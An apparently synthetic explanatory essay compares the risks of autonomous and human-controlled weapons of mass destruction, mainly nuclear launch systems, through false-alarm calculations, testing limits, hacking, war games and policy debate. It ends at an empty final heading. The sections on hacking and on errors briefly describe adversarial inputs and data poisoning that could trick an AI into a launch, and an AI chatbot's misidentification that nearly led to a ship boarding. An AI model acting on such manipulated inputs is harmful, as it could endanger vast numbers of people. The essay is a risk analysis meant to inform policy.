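# Do autonomous weapons of mass destruction pose different risks from the same weapons under human control?

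## Weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and human control

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. Because the first term describes a weapon's effects and the second describes how it is controlled, one weapon can be both. A nuclear warhead would do the same damage whether officers or a computer launched the missile carrying it, so any difference in the degree or kind of risk depends on what happens before the warhead arrives.

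### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Definitions of weapons of mass destruction usually start from one that the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments drew up in 1948. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) records that the commission listed atomic explosives, "radioactive material weapons" and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then added any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Radioactive material weapons, now called radiological weapons, spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A common modern usage covers only the four listed types, abbreviated as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

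Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) have no settled definition. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) cites a count of 20 different definitions within the US government alone and sorts them into two classes, by type of weapon and by effect. Neither is perfect. Definitions by type include ricin, a toxin best known for killing one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, while definitions by effect include the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kallenborn concludes that large, armed and fully autonomous drone swarms are WMD because they could kill on a mass scale and cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers. But this claim is about autonomy making ordinary explosives more dangerous. Comparing the same weapon under autonomous and human control requires holding the harmful material constant, and a definition by type is more useful for that.

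A weapon of mass destruction has a payload, a delivery system and a trigger. The payload is the harmful material, which may be a warhead, toxic agent or pathogen. The delivery system, such as a missile, bomber or sprayer, carries the payload to its target. The trigger determines whether the payload is used, and may be a chain of people and codes as well as a piece of hardware. Autonomy can change the delivery system without changing the trigger. *Autonomous Weapons*, a short fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is mostly about delivery, including the worry that drones suit chemical and biological agents better than missiles do.

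### From warning to effect

Triggering a weapon of mass destruction can be a long process. Nuclear retaliation includes all seven steps, because a state must first detect an attack before it can retaliate. A machine could in principle take over any of these steps.

| Link | What it settles | What a machine could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Is something happening? | Detect a missile launch by satellite or radar |
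| Assessment | Is it an attack, and whose? | Combine sensor data and rate the warning |
| Decision to use | Do the weapons go at all? | Order use when certain conditions hold |
| Authorisation | Do the forces receive a valid order? | Transmit, check or issue the codes |
| Delivery | How does the payload travel? | Steer a missile, or an aircraft with no crew |
| Choice of aim point | Where does it land? | Pick a target, or switch to another one |
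| Release | When exactly does the harm begin? | Set off a warhead or open a sprayer |

The links do not always come in this order. Planners can choose aim points long before any crisis. A state that attacks first has no incoming attack to sense or assess, so its chain begins with the decision.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that many countries already automate parts of early warning, command and control, and missile targeting. For decades this automation has relied on if-then rules written by human experts, as an airliner's autopilot does. It tends to be reliable in predictable settings and poor in ones those experts did not foresee. Human control of nuclear weapons has therefore always involved machines. It means that people perform certain steps in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, communication links,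 procedures and people that carries warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces.

The risk of automating a weapon depends greatly on which decisions are left to people. If a president orders a strike on a particular missile silo and the missile corrects its own course on the way, a person has decided whether, when and where to strike. A guidance failure would send the warhead to the wrong place, with possibly terrible results, but a person had already chosen war. If a program instead reads the sensors, concludes that an attack is under way and launches an identical missile, a failure could start a war that nobody chose. The Soviet Perimeter system was a partial step toward this kind of automation.

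The second case also shows that the autonomy need not be in the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes this point about conventional drones. They argue that the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and times the strikes may be making the lethal decision, even though people look for autonomy in the drone. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software too. The argument also applies to nuclear forces, where a fully automatic system could launch an old missile with no AI aboard.

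### What makes a weapon autonomous

There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The most influential definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that an operator fires at a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that hunts for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

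The wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses almost the same test in a position paper. It adds that because sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, the user cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

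Both definitions depend mainly on who selects the target. That works for a drone hunting vehicles but fits nuclear weapons poorly, since their targets may have been chosen years earlier and the most important question is whether anyone launches. The Department of Defense lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, so long as an operator keeps control over the selection of targets. Read literally, a computer that launched missiles at cities officers had picked in peacetime would count as semi-autonomous. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, and separate US policy covers nuclear launch, so this is more a gap in vocabulary than a loophole. The ICRC's concern with *when* force will be used comes closer to the problem.

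The broader term "delegation" is more useful for comparing risks. It means having a machine, rather than a person, make a decision about using a weapon. It covers both a drone that hunts targets and a computer that controls launches, and it puts the focus on which decision the machine now makes.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend as much on the instructions for its use as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. The drones can carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Someone could presumably lift that restriction without changing the payload. Sources also disagree about what fielded weapons can do. The Just Security article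 describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to find, choose and attack targets without an operator, whereas the CSIS analysis concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are also classified by a person's role in firing them. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person decides that it should. With a human *on* the loop, it fires unless a supervising person stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, it fires and no person is in a position to stop it. Just Security roughly matches the first to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the second to operator-supervised weapons, which the Pentagon counts as autonomous.

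The US Department of Defense requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the setting, and US policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

On-the-loop supervision is much less useful when the payload is a nuclear warhead. The directive describes supervision as the ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The supervisor of an automatic gun may see the first burst go wrong and switch the gun off. A single mistaken nuclear detonation already causes unacceptable damage, so the supervisor has to veto the strike before release, and for a ballistic missile in practice before launch. If the supervisor has thirty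 seconds to do so, the arrangement may be closer to having a human out of the loop than on it.

The labels also apply to one link at a time. A leader can be in the loop at the decision and still act on an assessment that no person has checked. Horowitz and colleagues also worry that people may surrender their judgement to the system during a crisis. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person who always presses the button when the screen turns red counts as a human in the loop but contributes very little judgement of their own.

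### Comparing the risks

There are four main pathways by which someone comes to suffer a WMD attack. In deliberate first use, those with the authority to attack choose to do so. Retaliation answers an attack that really happened. Mistaken use follows from an error, such as a false alarm (a warning of an attack that is not happening) or a technical fault. Unauthorised use is the work of somebody without the authority, for instance a rogue officer, a thief or a hacker. Over some period, say a decade, the expected harm is the sum

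$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of use by pathway $i$ and $h_i$ is the average harm if that happens. Delegation matters if it changes one of these terms or adds a new one:

$$\text{change} = \sum_i \left(p_i' h_i' - p_i h_i\right) + p_{\text{new}} h_{\text{new}}$$

The primes mark the values when a machine makes the decision. Even with a fixed payload, $h$ can vary, because harm also depends on how many weapons go off, where they land and whether anyone can stop the attack after the first.

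The total risk has to include every state's weapons, since one country's arrangements alter what its rivals do. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two sorts of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, through a malfunction, human error or weak control of its forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but does not realise that it has crossed an adversary's red line. Accidental escalation with WMD falls under mistaken or unauthorised use, but inadvertent escalation can lead to a deliberate first strike by the other side, which is a different category of risk.

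The terms also depend on one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 2% chance per decade of suffering a nuclear attack and an 80% chance of managing to retaliate if it does. The chance of retaliation is then 1.6%. If the attack and the retaliation would each do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 3.6 units. Automatic launch might make retaliation certain, in which case the expected harm would fall only if the chance of attack dropped below 1.8%, a tenth lower than before. This assumes that the automatic system never launches by mistake. Otherwise, the expected harm from mistaken launches and from the victim's response to them has to be added to the total.

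Delegating control to a machine could increase the total risk, create a new kind of risk by opening a pathway that has no counterpart under human control, or do both. If a machine mistook sunlight for missiles more often than officers do, the risk would be larger but not new, since officers can make that mistake too. The adversarial inputs that Horowitz and colleagues describe may create a new kind of risk. These are false data crafted so that a neural network misreads them with high confidence, and they might set off a launch without deceiving any human. The probability of such a launch could be tiny, in which case the weapon would pose a new kind of risk but be hardly more dangerous.

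The number of kinds of risk depends partly on how finely one divides the pathways. For example, one could classify the use of crafted data as a new method of unauthorised use rather than a separate kind of risk. This choice does not change the total risk. The kind of risk still matters in practice, because a safeguard against disloyal officers, such as requiring two people to turn two keys, does not protect against a program that needs no keys.

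People who compare autonomous and human-controlled weapons of mass destruction disagree mostly about which parts of the risk change with autonomy, and by how much. The delegation-risk view is that handing decisions to a machine adds serious risks that the same payload does not have under human control. On the human-decision view, the decisive risk lies in the payload and in human choices to use it, whatever the degree of autonomy. A smaller group holds that automatic retaliation makes attack less likely, because an attacker could no longer hope to escape nuclear retaliation.

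## The case that delegation adds new risks

*Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons* (Kallenborn, 2022) illustrates the risk of delegation with a false alarm from 1983. A Soviet early-warning computer reported with the highest confidence that the United States had launched missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. Kallenborn imagines a machine in Petrov's place, programmed to respond whenever confidence is high enough. With the same sensors and warheads, the error would have started a nuclear war.

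Others hold a more qualified version of this view. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to do some good in nuclear operations, for instance by getting orders through when communications are damaged. But in 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to run without human control in so dangerous a setting. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions. They doubt that swarms of autonomous drones with ordinary explosives could reach it soon, and they see far more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons. On their account, AI can raise the likelihood of a catastrophe that the payload makes possible.

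### Errors that nobody questions

An automatic launch program that misclassified a flash as a missile would order a launch as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. An officer who reviews the warning before the order is sent can consider factors outside the program, such as whether the two countries are in a crisis or whether an enemy would attack this way.

Designers can write some of those questions into the program as rules, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that the analysts who write the rules may not know what the signs of a coming nuclear attack would be. A country preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to fire back if struck. Neural networks learn patterns from data and don't need handwritten rules, but Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that people find it hard to see how such a network reached its decision, and that the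 network may not reach the same decision twice. If it gave a mistaken warning, an officer would have no reasoning to check for errors.

The machine might make fewer mistakes than a person, so the arguments so far do not settle whether it is more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's warning system produces one false alarm every ten years on average, and that the officer who checks the alarms wrongly passes 2% of the false ones. Mistaken launches would then happen about once every 500 years. A machine that acted on every alarm would launch by mistake about once every ten years, fifty times as often.

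Suppose also that real attacks come at a rate of 0.001 a year and that the sensors catch all of them. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 0.01$$

Attacks are so rare that even with a system that never misses one, 99 out of 100 alarms are false. An officer who disbelieved every alarm would nearly always be right.

Now let engineers build a much better system, with only 0.001 false alarms a year.

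| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Share that lead to a launch | Mistaken launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, officer checks | 0.1 | 2% | 0.002 (one in 500 years) |
| Old system acts alone | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| New system acts alone | 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) |
| New system, officer checks | 0.001 | 2% | 0.00002 (one in 50,000 years) |

The new system acting alone is safer than the old one with an officer, so someone could fairly cite it as a case where delegation reduced the risk of mistaken launch. But the improvement came from the better sensors, which a country can install while keeping the officer. As long as the officer can only block alarms, adding one can't increase the number of mistaken launches. The delegation-risk view therefore depends on the person catching some errors that the machine would miss, and it can hold even if machines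 are more accurate than people.

The benefit of the check shrinks as the machine improves. If the officer also wrongly rejects a fifth of real alarms, the check prevents about 490 mistaken launches for every justified retaliation lost with the old system, but only about five with the new one. The check is still worth keeping for anyone who thinks a mistaken nuclear launch is at least as bad as a failure to retaliate, but the case for it is no longer overwhelming. The 2% might not hold either, since automation bias could grow as the officer goes years without seeing the new system make a mistake.

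Governments also partly choose their false-alarm rate. Nuclear forces must always be ready to fire and never fire by mistake, and a lower threshold for alarm improves readiness but makes a mistaken launch more likely. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false warning, while US officials worry more about a false warning. A government that fears missing an attack could use better technology to catch more attacks without reducing the number of false alarms.

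Rautenbach (2022) writes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in nuclear decisions, but that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

### Too little evidence to train or test on

Nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a machine has no records of one to learn from. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) made this objection to a proposal to give AI a role in launching US nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues make the same point about warning of a surprise attack, where they say there is "zero actual data". They argue that a learning system could report that an adversary's forces were behaving unusually, but would have no basis for concluding that this meant an attack.

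This objection has probably weakened as a point about training. Newer AI models can reason about situations that they never met in training, as human analysts must. It is much harder to get around as a point about testing. If a system makes errors at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{no errors in } T \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To be 95% confident that the new system in the example has fewer than 0.001 false alarms a year, its owners would have to run it for about 3,000 years without a false alarm. Thirty years without one would barely rule out the old rate of 0.1 a year. Engineers could speed up the testing with simulated attacks, but the designers of a simulation don't know what a real attack looks like, and its accuracy depends on that knowledge.

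Horowitz and colleagues worry that a system's good performance during a long quiet period would lead governments to trust it in a crisis, when conditions are different and its peacetime record is little guide to how it will perform. They also describe a case of slanted data. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn the leadership when a pre-emptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Officers tended to feed it reports that fitted what their leaders already believed about American intentions, and its output then strengthened those beliefs. VRYAN could not launch weapons, but if it had been able to, the same biased reports could have produced an attack without anyone in Moscow deciding on one.

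### Interaction at machine speed

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for failures that arise when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody planned for. These accidents also happen in systems run by hand, but Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation makes them harder to stop because it increases "tight coupling", in which one event sets off the next with little time for anyone to notice and step in.

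The usual analogy is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to US regulators, a mutual fund's program began selling a huge number of stock-index futures at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. Although each program was doing roughly what its owner had built it to do, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it in a few minutes, before recovering most of the loss.

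Two automated nuclear forces could in principle fall into a similar loop. One side's system detects unusual activity and puts missiles on alert. The other side's system classifies the alert as preparation for an attack and puts its own missiles on alert, which the first system counts as confirmation of a threat. Diplomats might be able to clear up the misunderstanding in an afternoon, but they would have only minutes.

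The analogy is weaker in one respect, because trading programs deal thousands of times a second and nothing in nuclear strategy requires that. A launch system that responded only to nuclear explosions on its own territory would have very few chances to set off such a loop, while one that responded to warnings would have many. But the analogy is also too reassuring, because the exchanges could step in. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the stock exchanges later cancelled many of the worst trades. No third party can pause two nuclear forces or undo a detonation.

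Automation can also make an accident worse once it has begun. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russia programmed its missiles to switch back to their wartime targets in the United States if they were launched without a flight plan. A missile fired by accident would then head for an American target rather than empty ocean. In the sum set out earlier, this raises the harm $h$ even if the probability $p$ stays the same.

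### One flaw in every copy

In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, because all eight were running the same faulty software. Horowitz and colleagues use the case to show how a bug can go unnoticed until conditions change. It also shows how failures in machines can be correlated, whereas eight pilots would be unlikely to make the same navigation error at the same moment.

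A second check adds less protection when both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. If two officers check alarms independently and each wrongly passes 2% of false alarms, both will pass only 0.04% of them. Two copies of one program will pass the same false alarms, so the second adds no protection. Real officers fall in between, since they share training and often look at the same screen. A designer could also use two programs built by separate teams, though the teams might well make similar assumptions.

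Developers can eliminate the flaws beforehand only in small programs. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle, whose roughly 500,000 lines of code NASA made almost error-free through very laborious checking. The F-35 fighter, by comparison, has more than 20 million lines.

### The loss of someone who might refuse

A person in the chain of command can stop a deliberate order as well as a mistaken one. If a leader orders an unprovoked attack, the people who pass on the order and turn the keys can refuse, but software that checks only whether the codes are valid will carry it out. Delegation can therefore affect the risk of deliberate first use, even though a human made the original decision. In *Strangelove redux*, Michael Horowitz separates two dangers: automation bias in the officer on duty, and a system with no officer at all. Better training might help with the first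 but not the second.

Some governments might see this as an advantage. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. That would reduce the risk of a rogue officer but remove many of the people who could resist a reckless leader. How much protection is lost depends on how often officers would refuse such a leader's orders, and armed forces select and train them to obey.

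### Hacking and deception

Attackers can deceive a machine through its inputs. Besides the crafted data described earlier, Horowitz and colleagues discuss "data poisoning", in which someone tampers with a system's training examples so that it learns the wrong thing. Hackers can also take over the machine, as security researchers have done with the brakes and steering of cars. Either method could produce what strategists call catalytic escalation, in which a third party tricks two nuclear states into fighting each other.

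Control of a weapon is harder to regain when no person is nearby. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government that sends a nuclear-armed drone on patrol has in effect left the decision to start a nuclear war to a radio link and onboard software. A crew could cut the power to a hijacked system by hand, but a drone has no crew. The owners could remove the radio link to keep hackers out, but then they could not call the drone back. Losing control of a drone is a real danger. An American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, and Iran obtained its technology.

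People can be deceived too. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, concludes that the most dangerous cyberattacks on nuclear forces are those that corrupt information, because they are more feasible than destroying a command centre and can leave operators unable to trust anything they see. She worries mainly that people in that state will make bad decisions, but she also finds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber weaknesses. If that is right, corrupted data is more dangerous when a system acts on it automatically, unless designers can find a way to make the system equally cautious. Schneider also warns about parts that many weapons share, such as semiconductors and satellite navigation. An attacker who compromised those could disable a large part of an arsenal, though the operation would take years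 and would also threaten weapons under human control.

### War games on cyberattack and automation

Fear of hacking can lead people to delegate. The best evidence comes from a series of war games reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). The games had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. The first scenario began with a local uprising that the neighbour had stirred up. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

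The researchers told each team, at random, that it had an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a way to break into the neighbour's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch nuclear weapons. A vulnerability meant the neighbour could do the same to them.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had an exploit. They made up 21% of the teams with only an exploit and 11% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. The vulnerability didn't lead teams to use nuclear weapons. Many players on the vulnerable teams said it had made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

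Many of the vulnerable teams, however, responded by turning to automation or to predelegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another made lower-level commanders responsible for retaliating with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that plan, a cyberattack that killed nobody, or a computer fault that looked like a cyberattack, could have started a nuclear war.

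These results support the delegation-risk view only indirectly. Schneider and colleagues don't say how many teams chose automation, and they made the cyber threat deliberately extreme. Only about 16% of the players claimed nuclear expertise. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, so the games didn't test what would happen to a country that had automated its launch. Every use of nuclear weapons in the games was a deliberate human choice, mostly by players who thought they had an advantage. The games do make it plausible that leaders who feared losing control of their weapons would delegate some of that control in advance.

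### Six routes from AI to nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. AI makes nuclear decisions itself. It might authorise a launch or, after a human order, draw up a list of targets that nobody reviews.
2. AI speeds up conflict and leaves leaders less time to think. Even a false belief about what a rival's AI can do could have this effect.
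3. AI fails in systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as electricity grids or computers that supply intelligence, and the failure spreads.
4. AI-generated disinformation distorts what leaders know in a crisis, which a third party might exploit.
5. Attackers use AI to break into NC3, whether or not the NC3 contains any AI. The victim might also mistake an attack on conventional forces for one on its nuclear forces.
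6. AI elsewhere in the armed forces upsets the nuclear balance. Cheap naval drones that could track submarines, for example, might threaten a country's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so tempt its rival to attack first.

Only the first route requires a machine to decide whether to use the weapon. In the other five, a person can still decide whether to launch, though under worse conditions, so a ban on automatic launch would leave those routes open. Disinformation, for instance, may be a bigger problem for a president who reads the news than for a program that uses only radar data. The six routes are good reasons to think AI could increase nuclear risk, but most of them don't show that an autonomous weapon is more dangerous than the same weapon under human control.

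The routes also differ in likelihood. Horowitz and colleagues are sceptical of the submarine example because small drones have short-range sensors and poor communications underwater, and an attacker would need to find a country's whole fleet at nearly the same time. They accept that a government might panic anyway if it believed its submarines were exposed. It might then put its forces on higher alert or predelegate authority to launch.

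### Who would be responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the machine could make such mistakes, and they could not control what it later learned. The commander who sent it out didn't choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed and that using the weapon is therefore wrong.

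The argument depends on a gap between what the commander could foresee and what the machine did. The gap can be wide with a drone that hunts for tanks, because the commander may reasonably expect it to hit tanks and it hits a school bus instead. It is much narrower with a weapon of mass destruction. Anyone who switches on a system that can launch nuclear missiles at cities knows roughly what will happen if it fires. They may not know when or why it will fire, but people are commonly held responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others, as an engineer would be for wiring a bomb to an unreliable timer.

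This reply works best against the leader who orders the system to be built and the officer who activates it in a crisis. It is less convincing when responsibility is spread over decades. One government might approve the system, a contractor might write the software, a later government might lower the threshold, and an officer might inherit the system already switched on. Each might believe that a mistaken launch was very unlikely. All would bear some responsibility for accepting the risk, but none would have decided to attack on the day.

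Sparrow's argument is about justice, so it could be right even if delegation doesn't make a mistaken launch more likely. But weaker personal responsibility may also make such a launch more likely. An officer who must personally approve a launch has a strong reason to make sure the warning is real. Someone who approved one component of an automatic system years earlier has a much weaker reason to keep checking it, and after a nuclear war there might be no court left to decide who should have checked it.

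## The case that human decisions are the main risk

A machine can launch a nuclear weapon by mistake only if a government has first given it the power to launch. The risk that delegation adds in a given year is therefore roughly

$$\text{added risk} = P(\text{a state delegates}) \times \left(r_{\text{machine}} - r_{\text{human}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the annual chance of nuclear use with a machine or a person deciding. If there is a 2% chance that some state delegates, and delegation would add one percentage point to the annual chance of nuclear war, it contributes 0.02 percentage points. If people have even a 0.5% annual chance of starting a nuclear war deliberately, that risk is 25 times as large. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can think automatic launch would be very dangerous and still hold the human-decision view.

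Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that governments will not let AI decide on nuclear war, but that AI is making people more likely to start one.

### Why leaders would keep the decision

Singer's main reason is political. Ordering a nuclear strike would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who rise to lead countries are usually confident in their own judgement. They would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide whether to start a nuclear war. Voters would object too, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist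 Party. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have that authority. Singer thinks they found it easy to agree because neither would have considered giving the authority up.

The other reason is that armed forces want AI for different work. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and Iran kept moving and hiding its missiles. Each side had to find a target, hit it, check the result and start again, and AI can speed up that cycle. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance and don't expect to fire at them in quick cycles for months. Singer compares the conventional task to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and the nuclear one to burning a stationary haystack. A study Singer cites looked at more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military and found none for nuclear decisions.

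The haystack comparison applies to cities and missile silos but not to every nuclear target. Russia, China and North Korea keep some of their missiles on mobile launchers, and an enemy hoping to destroy them before launch would want AI for the same reasons as in Iran. Published requests for proposals might also leave out the most secret projects.

Other accounts of what armed forces want appear to conflict. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command and control. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives American examples. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop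 AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify threats, and in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates assessing an attack from deciding to use the weapons. None of them describes a military that wants a machine to decide on launch, but there is clearly interest in machines that help judge whether an attack is under way. Peters (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a similar position in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Peters thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but wants large language models to help the Pentagon understand how conflicts escalate.

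Singer is less convincing about advice. The article treats a leader as almost as unlikely to consult an AI about a nuclear strike as to hand over the decision. A reader commenting on the article questions whether a leader would really ignore an adviser who knew more than any human and could answer instantly, even if it were one adviser among many. The reader's doubt seems justified, because confident leaders consult advisers all the time, and an adviser can have a great deal of influence without any authority.

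Singer's case is also mainly about whether delegation will happen rather than whether it would be dangerous. Singer doubts it will happen partly because enemies could manipulate an AI's inputs and because there is no data on nuclear wars to train it on. Supporters of the delegation-risk view make the same points. The two sides could agree that no machine should control a launch and still disagree about how much effort to spend on preventing it.

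### Arms racing, misperception and shorter warnings

Singer thinks AI increases the danger of war in three ways, even while people remain in charge. One is an unusually intense arms race. In earlier races, a country could be well behind without feeling helpless. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, and its fleet was still a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700. Singer argues that leaders see the AI race as closer to all or nothing and fear a rival's lead could become permanent. They also don't know which uses of AI will matter most, so they can't tell how far behind they are.

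The Chinese example also shows a limit to this argument. If 600 warheads are enough to deter a country with 3,700, falling behind in AI should not leave China defenceless unless its rival's better AI threatens the warheads themselves. Fear could still drive leaders to act rashly, but several more human decisions would have to follow before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

Singer's next concern is misperception. Before the First World War, railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the defender, but many leaders believed they favoured the attacker. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI favours striking first. False beliefs about a rival's strength are also hard to correct, because analysts can count ships and missiles but have no good way to measure how an AI will perform in battle. AI-generated images and other disinformation have already misled heads of state.

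Such an error reportedly reached US forces recently. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. One source said the mistake "almost started a war". Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) adds that military aircraft were already in the air, and calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, whose team ran the war games on cyberattack, told Keating that there were bad intelligence officers before AI, but AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the information came from.

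People made every decision in this incident, as we would expect if human decisions are the main risk. But officials also found the error and called off the operation. CNN didn't report how they found it, so it is hard to know whether the checks were good or the officials were lucky.

The third concern is speed. Singer points to boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard, which launch on a rocket, then glide and manoeuvre towards a target. By steering around sensors and defences, they can get much closer before anyone detects them. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and decide how to respond, and Singer expects these weapons to cut that to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few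 days and had time to drop them.

AI may not be responsible for much of this. Gliders evade ground radar largely by flying lower than ballistic missiles, and infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches them. Shorter warnings also weaken Singer's central prediction. A government with eight minutes to respond has a stronger motive to automate its response than one with thirty, so a danger that Singer attributes to human decision-making could push states to delegate decisions to machines.

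### The record of past use

People deliberately ordered or carried out every past use of a weapon of mass destruction. German commanders released chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 with President Truman's approval. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

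This record is good evidence that people are willing to use these weapons, but very poor evidence that machines are safer, because hardly any machine has been in a position to use them. Even an error-prone system has no mistaken launches on its record if it has never operated.

The record so far also does not prove that human control is safe. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the risk had been constant over that time, this record would rule out an annual rate above about 3.7% with 95% confidence. But a rate of 3.7% a year means a 31% chance of nuclear use in a decade. The true rate could be far lower, and it has surely changed over the years.

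### What the payload determines

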